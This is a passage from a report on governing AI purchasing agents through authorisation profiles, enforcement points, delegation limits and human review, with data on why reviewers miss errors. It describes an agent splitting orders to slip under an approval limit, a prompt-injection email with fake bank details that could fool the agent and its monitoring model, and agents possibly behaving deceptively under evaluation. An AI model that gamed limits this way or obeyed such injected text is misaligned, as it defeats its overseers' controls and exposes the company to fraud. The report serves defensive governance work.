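| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests for release and for any later expansion | Deployment owner, with developers and subject matter experts |
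| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live monitoring, incident process, record of changes | IT and operations |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent and when they must look at it again | Governance or risk team |

A company can adjust the length of each section to the risk. An experiment with a note-taking agent might need a page, while a business-critical deployment would need much more. The record may also help with regulators, for instance as evidence of the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

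The manufacturer's head of purchasing starts with section A. She writes that the agent's mission is to reorder stocked parts from approved suppliers before any production line runs short. Choosing new suppliers, negotiating contracts and buying machinery are out of scope. If the production forecast changes by more than 30% in a week, the agent must stop and refer the matter to a buyer.

A vague mission can cause trouble even without an attack or a technical fault. In an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Audrey Duet, one of the Forum's staff on the playbook, describes a Stockholm café that the startup Andon Labs handed to an AI agent called Mona. The agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet blames unclear boundaries and loose objectives, though poor planning by the model could also explain the orders. Andon Labs was testing what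 agents do without human oversight, so the case doesn't show how they behave under an ACAP. Still, a rule limiting purchases to ingredients for the menu would have stopped many of the orders. The manufacturer could likewise limit its agent to parts used in its current products.

In section B, the head of purchasing lists the systems the agent uses: the stock records, the production forecast, the ordering system and a company email account. Each connection through the Model Context Protocol needs its own entry, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it. She also assigns the agent the lowest of the playbook's three context tiers, because it works inside the company's own systems. The correct tier could change without her knowledge if a supplier starts using its own agent to answer sales emails.

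### Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions

Section C divides the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The agent may take a permitted action alone and a conditional one only after passing a checkpoint. It may not take a prohibited action at all, even if a supervisor would happily approve it. The manufacturer's list might begin like this:

| Permitted | Conditional | Prohibited |
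|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels and forecasts | Order parts for more than $2,000 and up to $20,000, with a buyer's approval | Place an order above $20,000 |
| Order parts for up to $2,000 from an approved supplier | Cancel an order for a critical part, with a production planner's approval | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Ask a supplier for a delivery date | Order anything after reaching the daily cap, with a buyer's approval | Add a supplier or change its own permissions |

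The $2,000 limit is lower than the $5,000 per order that the manufacturer's risk team would accept from an established purchasing agent, because the World Economic Forum recommends conservative limits for a first release. The $20,000 limit matches the buyer's own authority. She couldn't place a $30,000 order herself, so she can't approve one from the agent.

The prohibition on changing bank details protects against a common fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks a company to send future payments to a new account. An agent that reads the company's email will receive such requests. If the manufacturer made the change conditional on a buyer's approval, a busy buyer might approve it along with the day's orders. Under a prohibition, someone in accounts has to make the change separately, preferably after telephoning the supplier on a number already on file.

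No list can cover everything an agent might try. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, therefore proposes denying any consequential action that the company has not explicitly permitted. The World Economic Forum's default of minimum privilege suggests the same approach. For example, if the purchasing agent finds a way to sell surplus bolts online, the company should be able to block the sale without showing that the list forbids it.

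Section C also contains a register of consequential events. For each one, the company writes down why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and where it goes if that person doesn't respond. The manufacturer's register could include these two entries:

| | Order above $2,000 | Cancelling an order for a critical part |
|---|---|---|
| Why it matters | Commits the company to pay | Could stop a production line |
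| Reversible? | Usually, until the supplier ships | Only if the supplier still has the parts |
| Checkpoint | Ordering system holds the order | Ordering system holds the cancellation |
| Approver | Buyer on duty | Production planner |
| Escalation | Head of purchasing, after four hours | Plant manager, after one hour |

A cancellation requires no spending, so a scheme based only on spending would let the agent cancel anything. The register requires the company to consider other kinds of harm too. The playbook allows some checkpoints to use fixed software rules instead of a person, which is more practical at scale. For example, the ordering system can confirm that a supplier is on the approved list, while a buyer judges whether a $15,000 order makes sense.

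### Why a limit per order is not enough

Suppose the agent places an order for $1,900 on a Friday evening, and a fault stops the ordering system from returning a confirmation. The agent treats the order as failed and places it again. If it repeats this every two minutes, it will have placed 400 orders by Saturday morning:

400 × $1,900 = $760,000

Every order is below $2,000, so none needs approval, but together they total more than fifteen times the $50,000 that the manufacturer's board would let an agent commit in a day without a person involved. A daily cap of $10,000 would let the agent place five orders, worth $9,500 in total, before the ordering system held the sixth for a buyer.

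The World Economic Forum mentions spend caps and rate limits, but mainly to control the cost of running the agent, which can grow if the agent repeatedly calls a model or tool. A company should apply similar limits to the agent's purchases and count related orders together. Suppose the manufacturer's agent needs 500 bearings at $19 each, a $9,500 purchase that requires approval. It could avoid approval by placing five orders for 100 bearings at $1,900 each, and the total would still fit under the daily cap. The agent may do this without intending to evade the limit, because it has learned from the system's responses that small orders go through faster. The ordering system can prevent this by treating all orders for the same part within a week as one.

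### Giving every limit an enforcement point

Under the World Economic Forum's completion test for section D, every limit in section C needs a technical enforcement point, a place in the software where the limit takes effect. For the manufacturer, these might be:

- The ordering system refuses any order above $2,000 from the agent's account unless a buyer has approved it.
- The approval screen accepts buyers' accounts only and refuses orders above $20,000.
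- The ordering system keeps a running total of the agent's unapproved orders and holds any that would exceed the daily cap.
- The agent's account has no write access to supplier records, including bank details.

An instruction in the agent's prompt does not count as an enforcement point, because the model may not follow it. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails the agent new bank details, claiming that the head of purchasing has already approved the change. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text from outside alters what an agent does. The agent may treat the email as genuine and try to update the supplier's record despite its instructions, but the attempt fails if its account cannot write to that record. A second model monitoring the first might catch the fraud, but the same email could mislead it too, so the playbook does not let a company rely on AI oversight alone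 for a critical limit.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached a similar view in October 2026. Its principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, according to *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own and wants access decisions to be deterministic. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not satisfy all ten principles, so a company may find some of its limits hard to enforce with the software it has.

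Some limits are hard to enforce because they depend on purpose. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft, points out that a technical credential can state which actions a system may take without capturing the purposes and conditions behind the permission. The manufacturer's ordering system can check that an order is for $1,800 and goes to an approved supplier, but not that the factory needs the parts. Shajari similarly notes that writing a requirement into a profile does not guarantee that it will be met if software cannot observe or enforce it. The manufacturer could replace "order only what is needed" with a rule that software can check, such as no more than six weeks' stock of any part. A buyer should decide where no such rule exists.

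An authorisation can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. Shajari recounts a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorisation. To prevent this, he numbers each version of an agent's authority and checks the number again just before the action takes effect. If the manufacturer cut the agent's $20,000 limit to $10,000 on Tuesday, a $15,000 order that a buyer approved on Monday would need a new decision. Shajari's prototype rejected out-of-date actions in a simulated trading system, which is encouraging, but he tested only one prototype in one field.

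The software's settings may also stop matching the document. An engineer might raise the order limit to $3,000 during a busy week while section C still gives $2,000. The World Economic Forum expects ACAPs to become machine-readable files that the software can enforce directly, which would remove much of this problem. Vendors are moving in that direction. Biometric Update's *Nuggets launches authority platform for governing enterprise AI agents* describes a product that can restrict a purchasing agent to approved suppliers and refer orders above a limit to a person, although the article reports no independent test.

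### The two gates before release

The company assigns a final risk tier only after designing the controls. The World Economic Forum puts the architecture first because the same agent can be fairly safe with one set of tools and dangerous with another. The manufacturer's chief operating officer, as risk owner, considers how harm could occur, including through prompt injection, data leaks and an agent gradually departing from its goal. She also considers shared components, because if five of the company's agents use the same model, one weakness in it could affect all five at once. The tier she assigns determines how much testing section E requires.

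This gives the company a useful check, because the people who want the agent also write its tests. The head of purchasing might be satisfied with a test on fifty routine orders, but if the risk owner puts the agent in a high tier, the risk owner can also require evidence of how it handles fake emails, sudden price rises and failures of the ordering system.

The first gate comes before anyone builds the system for live use. To pass it, the company must have completed sections A to C and designed the controls and tests in sections D and E. It must be able to describe the agent's work from start to finish and show that the planned software can enforce every limit. The deployment owner and the risk owner must both approve the draft. If anything is missing, the team completes it.

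Engineers then build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox that resembles the live system but prevents irreversible actions. The playbook calls for realistic difficulties, such as incomplete information and broken tools, and for repeated runs to check that the agent performs consistently. It also advises testers to consider that an agent might behave deceptively during evaluation. Each result must refer to a particular version of the system. If the manufacturer tests the agent with one model and releases it with another, the results no longer describe the agent that will place orders.

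The sandbox trial should also test the people who oversee the agent. The manufacturer could send the agent a fake request to change a supplier's bank account at 4 p.m. on a Friday and see whether the alert reaches anyone. It could also check whether the buyer on duty can pause the agent or has to wait until an engineer returns on Monday.

At the second gate, the company decides whether to let the agent operate. It needs to show that:

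- the controls work in the live environment and nobody can bypass them in normal operation
- the test results meet the thresholds for the risk tier
- monitoring, alerts and the process for handling incidents are running
- the deployment owner, the risk owner and any required security or compliance staff have signed section G

The staff responsible must also be able to pause the agent, revoke its access and return the work to people without delay. The deployment owner then takes formal responsibility for live operation. Section G includes a date for the next review because the approval covers the agent and conditions the company tested.

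### Agents that call other agents

The World Economic Forum treats agents that work together in one deployment as a single system with one ACAP. If an agent calls another that has its own ACAP, the second agent may do only what both authorisations allow.

Suppose a hotel's maintenance agent may spend up to $5,000 on a repair. It calls the hotel group's purchasing agent, which may spend up to $20,000. Their combined authority is the smaller of the two limits:

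min($5,000, $20,000) = $5,000

The maintenance agent therefore cannot buy a $12,000 boiler by asking a more powerful agent to do it. The lower limit also applies if the agent with the higher limit makes the call, and adding a third agent could lower the limit but never raise it. The rule also covers other permissions. If the maintenance agent may buy only plumbing parts and the purchasing agent may use only three suppliers, together they may buy only plumbing parts, and only from those three suppliers.

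To enforce this, the ordering system needs a record of who started the request. If it receives only the purchasing agent's login, it will apply the $20,000 limit and accept the order for the boiler. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem: a system with more authority acts for one with less and uses its own permissions instead of the requester's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that every handover preserve the chain from the original person or institution to the agent that finally acts. It also recommends that each permission specify a value limit, an expiry date and whether an agent may pass it on.

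*AgentCap* (2026), a paper on runtime authorisation, proposes software with similar rules. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's permission cannot exceed the first's in budget, duration or the number of further handovers. But if the maintenance agent has $5,000 left for the day and gives three other agents $5,000 each, they could spend $15,000 between them, so all three should draw on the same $5,000.

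Applied too literally, the rule would block ordinary work. At the manufacturer, a stock agent with no spending authority might report that bolts are running low, and the purchasing agent would then order more. If the report counted as a call, their combined limit would be zero and the purchasing agent could never buy the bolts. *AgentCap* distinguishes sharing information from transferring authority, so an agent that receives information acts under its own permissions. A company that adopts the playbook needs to draw this distinction in its ACAPs. It should also make the purchasing agent check the stock records itself, because a faulty stock agent could otherwise trigger many unnecessary orders by reporting shortages.

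The World Economic Forum warns that agents can each stay within their authorisations and still breach company policy together. For example, three agents might separately order the same urgent part, each within its limit, and leave the manufacturer with three times the stock it needs.

### A promotion gate with numbers

Suppose the purchasing agent works well and the head of purchasing wants to raise its unsupervised limit from $2,000 to $5,000. This is a promotion, so the manufacturer must meet the gate it wrote into section E and record new approvals in section G. The World Economic Forum wants evidence from live operation before any such expansion but gives no numbers, so the manufacturer requires 300 consecutive orders without an error.

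How much would this prove? If the agent makes an error on a fraction *p* of its orders, and each order is independent of the others, the chance of 300 correct orders in a row is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An agent with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time, so 300 error-free orders support an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of trials (3 ÷ 300 = 1%).

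A 1% error rate may or may not be good enough. At that rate, an agent that places ten orders a day over 250 working days could make about 25 mistakes a year. At the new limit, those mistakes could involve up to $125,000 of orders, although the manufacturer could probably cancel or return some of them. Human buyers also make mistakes, and the manufacturer should find out how many before it sets the threshold. Evidence of an error rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 orders without an error, which would take more than a year to collect. A single error among the 300 orders would raise the upper bound on the error rate to roughly 1.6%.

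The calculation depends on the orders being independent, and they probably aren't. Orders from the same supplier tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on the agent reading the same price list correctly. If the 300 orders came in 30 batches of ten, and all the orders in a batch always succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 9.5%.

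The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but the developer may update the model, a supplier may change its catalogue, or prices may jump during a shortage. Shajari separates evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the current situation. The record of 300 successful orders is still valid after a shortage begins, but it may show little about how the agent will buy scarce parts. The promotion also changes conditions, because a $4,500 order is more likely than a $1,500 one to involve expensive or unusual parts. A perfect record on small orders is therefore weak evidence for larger ones.

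The manufacturer already has better evidence. Orders from $2,000 to $20,000 need a buyer's approval, so buyers have been reviewing the agent's proposed orders of $2,000 to $5,000 since its release. The company can check how many of these were correct as proposed. It should not rely on the approval rate alone, because tired or deferential buyers may let mistakes through. A second buyer could examine a sample without seeing the first buyer's decision.

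The manufacturer might therefore require 300 proposed orders between $2,000 and $5,000, spread over at least fifteen suppliers and at least three months, and repeat the sandbox tests on the current version of the agent. This would cover more of the situations the agent will meet, although the orders would still not be fully independent. If the agent passes, the risk owner could first raise the limit to $3,000. She might also keep the daily cap at $10,000, so that the agent cannot commit more in one day than it can now.

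### What the playbook leaves open

The playbook is for practitioners, and its table of owners assigns every step to deployment owners, engineers, operations staff or risk and governance teams, and none to the board. This is right for an agent that buys $2,000 of bolts, because a purchase that small doesn't need directors' attention. But the same table would apply to an agent that moves $50 million between bank accounts. The playbook advises companies to match an agent's risk tier to their existing approval thresholds, and a board could use this to keep the highest tier as a reserved matter.

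A larger gap is that the playbook forbids an agent to pass on authority it does not hold, but does not expressly apply the same rule to the deployment owner and risk owner who sign the ACAP. A manager who may spend $20,000 could not give a deputy a limit of $50,000, but nothing in section G would stop her from signing an ACAP that gave an agent that limit. A company can fix this by adding a line to section G that identifies each signatory's own authority under the delegation scheme.

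Problems between companies are harder to fix. Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts a price from a supplier's sales agent, but the sales agent had no authority to offer the discount. Each company can produce its own ACAP, and the two documents may conflict on whether there is a deal. The playbook does not resolve this conflict. It suggests that agents might one day carry a "passport" with verifiable details of their authority, but the necessary infrastructure is far from ready. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist said in November 2026 that no one has yet built a way to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority. Even proof that a person may represent a company is often weak.

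The American Arbitration Association has proposed a partial solution, the Legal Context Protocol. As Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes it, the protocol lets agents find and verify a transaction's legal terms, each party's consent and the process for resolving disputes. If both companies had adopted it, they would know how to resolve their dispute over the discount, but the protocol would not show the manufacturer's agent in advance whether the sales agent was allowed to offer it.

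In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, Montenegro (2026), an analyst, discusses another standard, the Agent Control Standard. He argues that companies authorise goals while agents take actions that nobody authorised individually. No control that operates while the agent is running can reconstruct an authorisation that nobody recorded. The ACAP partly addresses this problem, because section C authorises types of action as well as a goal. But when the purchasing agent chooses between two approved suppliers for an $1,800 order, a person has authorised only the range of choices. This seems acceptable for bolts, where the sums are small and either supplier would do.

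The World Economic Forum calls the ACAP an early contribution to a standard and expects to revise it as agents change and failures expose gaps. It has not published a completed example, which makes the form harder to judge. As of November 2026, no company appears to have published results from using the form, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of whether it prevents mistakes.

The commentary so far is thin. Genesys' *How CX leaders can scale agentic AI* recommends an "ACAP-style approach" to customer service, but Genesys sells AI agents, contributed to the Forum's work on them and describes only hypothetical uses. The Sociable's *Onboarding AI agents can be like onboarding new employees* (2026) mainly criticises language that treats agents as the equals of employees, and it does not examine whether the form works. The objection has some force, but a company could call the purchasing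 agent a tool throughout its ACAP and keep the same limits. Shajari mentions the ACAP in a single clause, as one of several attempts to separate what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do.

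## Where human judgement should remain, and when review fails

The manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a buyer's approval to place an order above $2,000. That protects the company only if the buyer would notice a bad order, and recent experiments suggest that people who check an AI system's work often miss serious mistakes. A company has to choose which decisions need a person, and then find out whether that person can make them properly.

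### Which decisions the guidance keeps for people

Between them, AICD and the World Economic Forum single out four kinds of decision for human judgement, though neither publishes a list of decisions that only people may make.

The World Economic Forum's playbook sets the strictest limits on irreversible acts. An AI agent at the manufacturer might suggest scrapping an old casting mould to free up space. A person should approve this before the mould leaves the building, because a replacement could take months to make.

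Legal commitments are similar because the company may be unable to get out of them. If an agent signed a five-year warehouse lease, the manufacturer would still be bound by it after people had forgotten why the agent chose that warehouse.

Human judgement should also remain in decisions about individuals. AICD recommends human review of AI output, particularly where the stakes are high, and a process for explaining AI-driven decisions to the people they affect. It warns that even a small bias can do significant harm once a system applies it to thousands of cases. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions made solely by machines. In Australia, introducing AI often counts as a major workplace change when it is likely to affect employees significantly, and the employer must then consult them and consider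 ways to reduce the harm.

Finally, there are ethical questions that the law doesn't settle. AICD expects boards to ask, "We can, but should we?" Suppose the purchasing agent saves the work of three clerks. The company could dismiss them or train them to manage suppliers. Both may be lawful, and an agent can estimate the cost of each, but the choice depends on what the company thinks it owes its staff.

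### Competence and accountability

Some of these reasons depend on how good AI systems are, and some don't.

A decision may stay with a person because a person currently makes it better. AICD warns, for example, that agents can struggle with ambiguity, a reason that applies only to the current stage of the technology. The case for reviewing an agent's output also weakens as the output improves. AICD already accepts that AI can outperform many human experts at well-defined, repetitive tasks. A buyer who checks the arithmetic on an order is probably worse at it than the software.

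A decision may also stay with a person because somebody has to answer for it. This reason still applies as models improve, because even a perfect AI purchasing agent has no legal duties and nothing to lose.

| Decision | Main reason to keep a person | Would a more reliable agent weaken the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible act | Nobody can correct a mistake | Largely, since the company needs whichever check is more reliable |
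| Legal commitment | Someone with authority must stand behind it | No, but that person can authorise a class of commitments in advance |
| Decision about an individual | The person affected may need an explanation, and someone able to change the result | Only partly |
| Ethical choice | The people who answer for the company should choose its values | No |

Companies sometimes use accountability to justify more approvals than it requires. It requires a person to grant the AI agent's authority and be able to withdraw it, but not to approve every order the agent places. A chief operating officer can answer for 10,000 bolt orders she never saw, provided that she authorised the range of orders and could stop them.

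An approval doesn't always make someone accountable in a useful sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of law, economics and security, describes two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons. "Tracing" requires that the behaviour can be traced back to a person who understood it and could influence it. If a buyer approves a hundred orders without reading them, and one is for 200,000 bolts, the company can find her name in the log, but the tracing condition isn't met because she didn't know what she was approving.

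Accountability for a particular act therefore depends on the reviewer's competence. Review could become harder as agents improve. If an agent bases an order on forty pages of price data, the buyer reviewing it may find it harder to judge than earlier orders that contained obvious mistakes.

### Approval, supervision, later review and fixed rules

People can check an agent's act before, during or after it happens, and software can enforce a rule without anyone looking.

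| Control | At the manufacturer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act (human in the loop) | A buyer approves a $15,000 order | Can stop a mistake before it costs anything | Slow, and the buyer may stop reading |
| Supervision with power to stop (human on the loop) | A buyer watches orders arrive and can pause the agent | One person can cover many actions | She may notice too late |
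| Review afterwards | An auditor samples last month's orders | Leaves time to look for patterns | Comes after the goods have arrived |
| Fixed rule enforced by software | The ordering system refuses an unapproved supplier | Works at any volume and doesn't tire | Catches only what someone foresaw |

Approval before the act is the obvious choice for a single large decision, such as the warehouse lease, and Sharma wants pause points of this kind for high-stakes actions. But it works badly for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that people cannot approve each action when an agent plans and acts over a long task, because existing oversight models are designed for a person who receives one output at a time.

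KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a paper for boards, expects companies to move from approving AI agents' actions to supervising the agents as they become more reliable. It says this move should be deliberate, based on risk and supported by testing. It advises directors to ask whether someone is accountable for supervising each system, and whether management has tested the means of overriding it and shutting it down. This is sensible, because a company can slip out of approval by accident when its approvers stop reading requests, and if nobody has set up proper monitoring, it then has neither approval nor supervision.

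Reviewing an agent's work afterwards takes little effort and suits work that the company can correct, such as filing invoices, but it is a poor substitute for watching the agent work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its finished output alone, and that tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions it might take. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while they run. For example, an auditor may see that an agent bought bolts at a good price, but won't learn that it promised the supplier next year's business to get that price unless the record includes the agent's emails.

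The guidance differs most on whether a consequential act can go ahead without human review. The World Economic Forum accepts that it can, since at scale a fixed software rule can serve as the checkpoint. AICD leans towards human review. It says AI does not replace the oversight role of the board and individual directors, and repeats the Australian government's advice to maintain meaningful human oversight, with the ability to intervene where necessary.

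AICD and the World Economic Forum disagree less than they seem to. Human supervisors can keep the ability to intervene while letting most actions go ahead under a rule. AICD does not ask for approval of every action, and the World Economic Forum still expects human supervisors to handle checkpoints for consequential events. But the two would probably treat a rejected job applicant differently. Under the World Economic Forum's approach, a company could write a rule that rejects anyone without a forklift licence and let the agent apply it. Under AICD's advice on high-stakes output, a person would review the rejection.

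A company could decide where to keep human judgement by asking whether a rule captures everything that matters. A ban on orders above $20,000 does, because the company cares about the amount and software can read it. A rule against interviewing applicants without a licence may not, since an applicant could have a foreign licence or a test already booked. A person reviewing the application can notice when the rule gives a silly result, and the applicant has someone to complain to.

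### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that companies use for recruitment, credit scoring and the management of workers. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

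Companies that use these systems also have duties, including providing competent human oversight, according to Data Protection Report's legal commentary *The EU AI Act* (2026). At the manufacturer, a personnel officer overseeing an agent that ranks job applicants would need training, enough time, and the authority to overrule it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each act. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric features such as faces, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, supervision by someone who can stop the system could be enough, depending on the risk and the setting. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would probably fall outside the article, because buying bolts is not a high-risk use.

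The EU AI Act's human oversight duty does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect in 2028.

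A company that buys an AI recruitment agent today may well still be using it in December 2027, so it makes sense to ask the vendor now how a person would stop it. The law can require that people be able to oversee the system and that the company appoint a competent reviewer, but that reviewer may still approve the two-hundredth application without reading it.

### The supervision paradox

The World Economic Forum calls it a "supervision paradox" when an agent's actions become too complex for its human supervisors to judge. Companies add human supervision because they don't fully trust the agent, but supervisors may become less able to check it as it becomes more capable.

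Human review fails for several reasons at once. Supervisors' attention declines over a shift, and an agent may act faster than anyone can review its actions. Supervisors may also lack the expertise to evaluate a model's reasoning, which can be opaque even to specialists. They tend to defer to the agent's recommendation, which makes review a formality. At the manufacturer, a tired buyer with forty more requests waiting might see a plausible explanation and a green "approve" button.

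The playbook suggests four remedies:

- Rotate the people who approve requests.
- Manage reviewers' attention through set procedures.
- Set time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed.
- Test reviewers regularly with cases whose correct answer the company already knows.

Rotating reviewers should help with fatigue, but a new reviewer may know less about the work. A buyer who has ordered castings for ten years may spot a strange price that her replacement from accounts would accept. The company should rotate review among people who know the work, though a small company may not have enough of them.

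A time limit on approval is useful only if the company decides what happens when it expires. If the ordering system treats no reply as approval, an agent's riskiest orders will go through unreviewed when the buyer is too busy to respond. The safer default is to hold the order and pass it to someone else. Holding an order can also do damage, for example when a production line is waiting for the part, so the company needs a second approver it can reach.

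Known-answer cases are the most valuable of the four because they measure whether review works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, including for badly placed approval gates. If the manufacturer's agent agrees a price by email before it asks the buyer to approve the order, she is reviewing a deal the supplier thinks is done. A test with a fake supplier would reveal both the misplaced gate and any lapse in her attention.

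*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents that work across several organisations, adds that reviewers need the authority to stop the agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect, as well as to approve what it does. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. A buyer who places a few orders herself each week will know what castings cost this year. If she only approves the agent's orders, she may eventually have only its earlier orders to compare them with.

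The World Economic Forum offers no evidence on how well its remedies work. Most of them address fatigue, and none would give a reviewer expertise she doesn't have. If nobody at the company can judge an agent's decisions, the company should narrow the agent's task until somebody can.

### Experiments on people who review AI output

The largest recent experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment where Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

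Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, an AI classifier that checks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports the overlap between the two. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so both must have caught the remaining 137. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped:

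137 + 800 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%

The human reviewers would have added barely half a percentage point to the classifier's result, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through.

These figures need some caution because Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A buyer who might have to explain a $15,000 order to her manager would probably take more care, and she can understand an order more easily than many people can understand a computer command. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many bad orders she would catch. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to her, because a queue of purchase orders is also long, repetitive and mostly harmless.

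The result doesn't justify handing a company's most important limits to a classifier. An 11% miss rate is far too high for changes to a supplier's bank details, which is one reason to prefer a fixed rule there. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense if they review such changes rarely and slowly, but not if they have already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

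*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used three studies of twelve participants each to test whether a better display helps reviewers. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research that operates a web browser. Participants in the first study worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents. Each ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, read its log and correct it.

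| Task | Wrong results, among attempts that finished |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the single failure with the pizza, the agent's log recorded three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. A company should therefore show reviewers the facts from its own systems. If the manufacturer's buyer sees only the agent's statement that stock is down to 400 bolts, she has nothing to check it against.

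The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary that set out the task's requirements worked best, so the team built a new interface around the requirements and the agent's assumptions.

In the last study, participants found errors faster with the new interface. Their time fell by 0.65 in Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This is a fairly large effect. Accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 higher with the new interface. With twelve people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a company that plans to solve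 its review problem with a better dashboard should worry that the dashboard may mainly produce faster and more confident approvals.

Review can also fail when the reviewer is an expert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged questions with help from an AI system that was usually right, and it was difficult to give them useful assistance. Such a system is hard to supervise because reviewers are usually right to agree with it.

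All of this evidence is limited because no one in the experiments was approving purchases for their own employer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that controlled research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks. The experiments show that review can fail badly under conditions that many companies would recognise, but they don't show how often a particular company's reviewers fail.

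### How people use agents at work

Observational studies avoid the artificial tasks of experiments but make it harder to establish causes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

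Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

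The same research found that, among customers who build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This fits the supervision paradox, in which the work people find easiest to check is also the work that least needs checking.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. If the share were that low in an ordinary company, a person could review every irreversible action. But it may be higher there, because nearly half the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the actions and could not see its customers' wider systems, so it may have missed both irreversible effects and human checks.

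Users are more critical when asked about something worth thinking about. According to Anthropic's August figures, they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not necessarily indicate carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found an error. Still, the gap suggests that a company might get more from its reviewers by asking them fewer, larger questions. The manufacturer's buyer could approve a weekly purchasing plan, with quantities and a budget, and see individual orders only if they depart from it.

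### How much one reviewer can handle

Suppose the manufacturer's agents take 2,000 actions a day and its policy sends 5% of them to a person. Each review takes six minutes:

2,000 × 5% = 100 reviews

100 × 6 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours

The company has one reviewer, who can spend six hours a day on this work:

360 minutes ÷ 6 minutes = 60 reviews, or 3% of 2,000 actions

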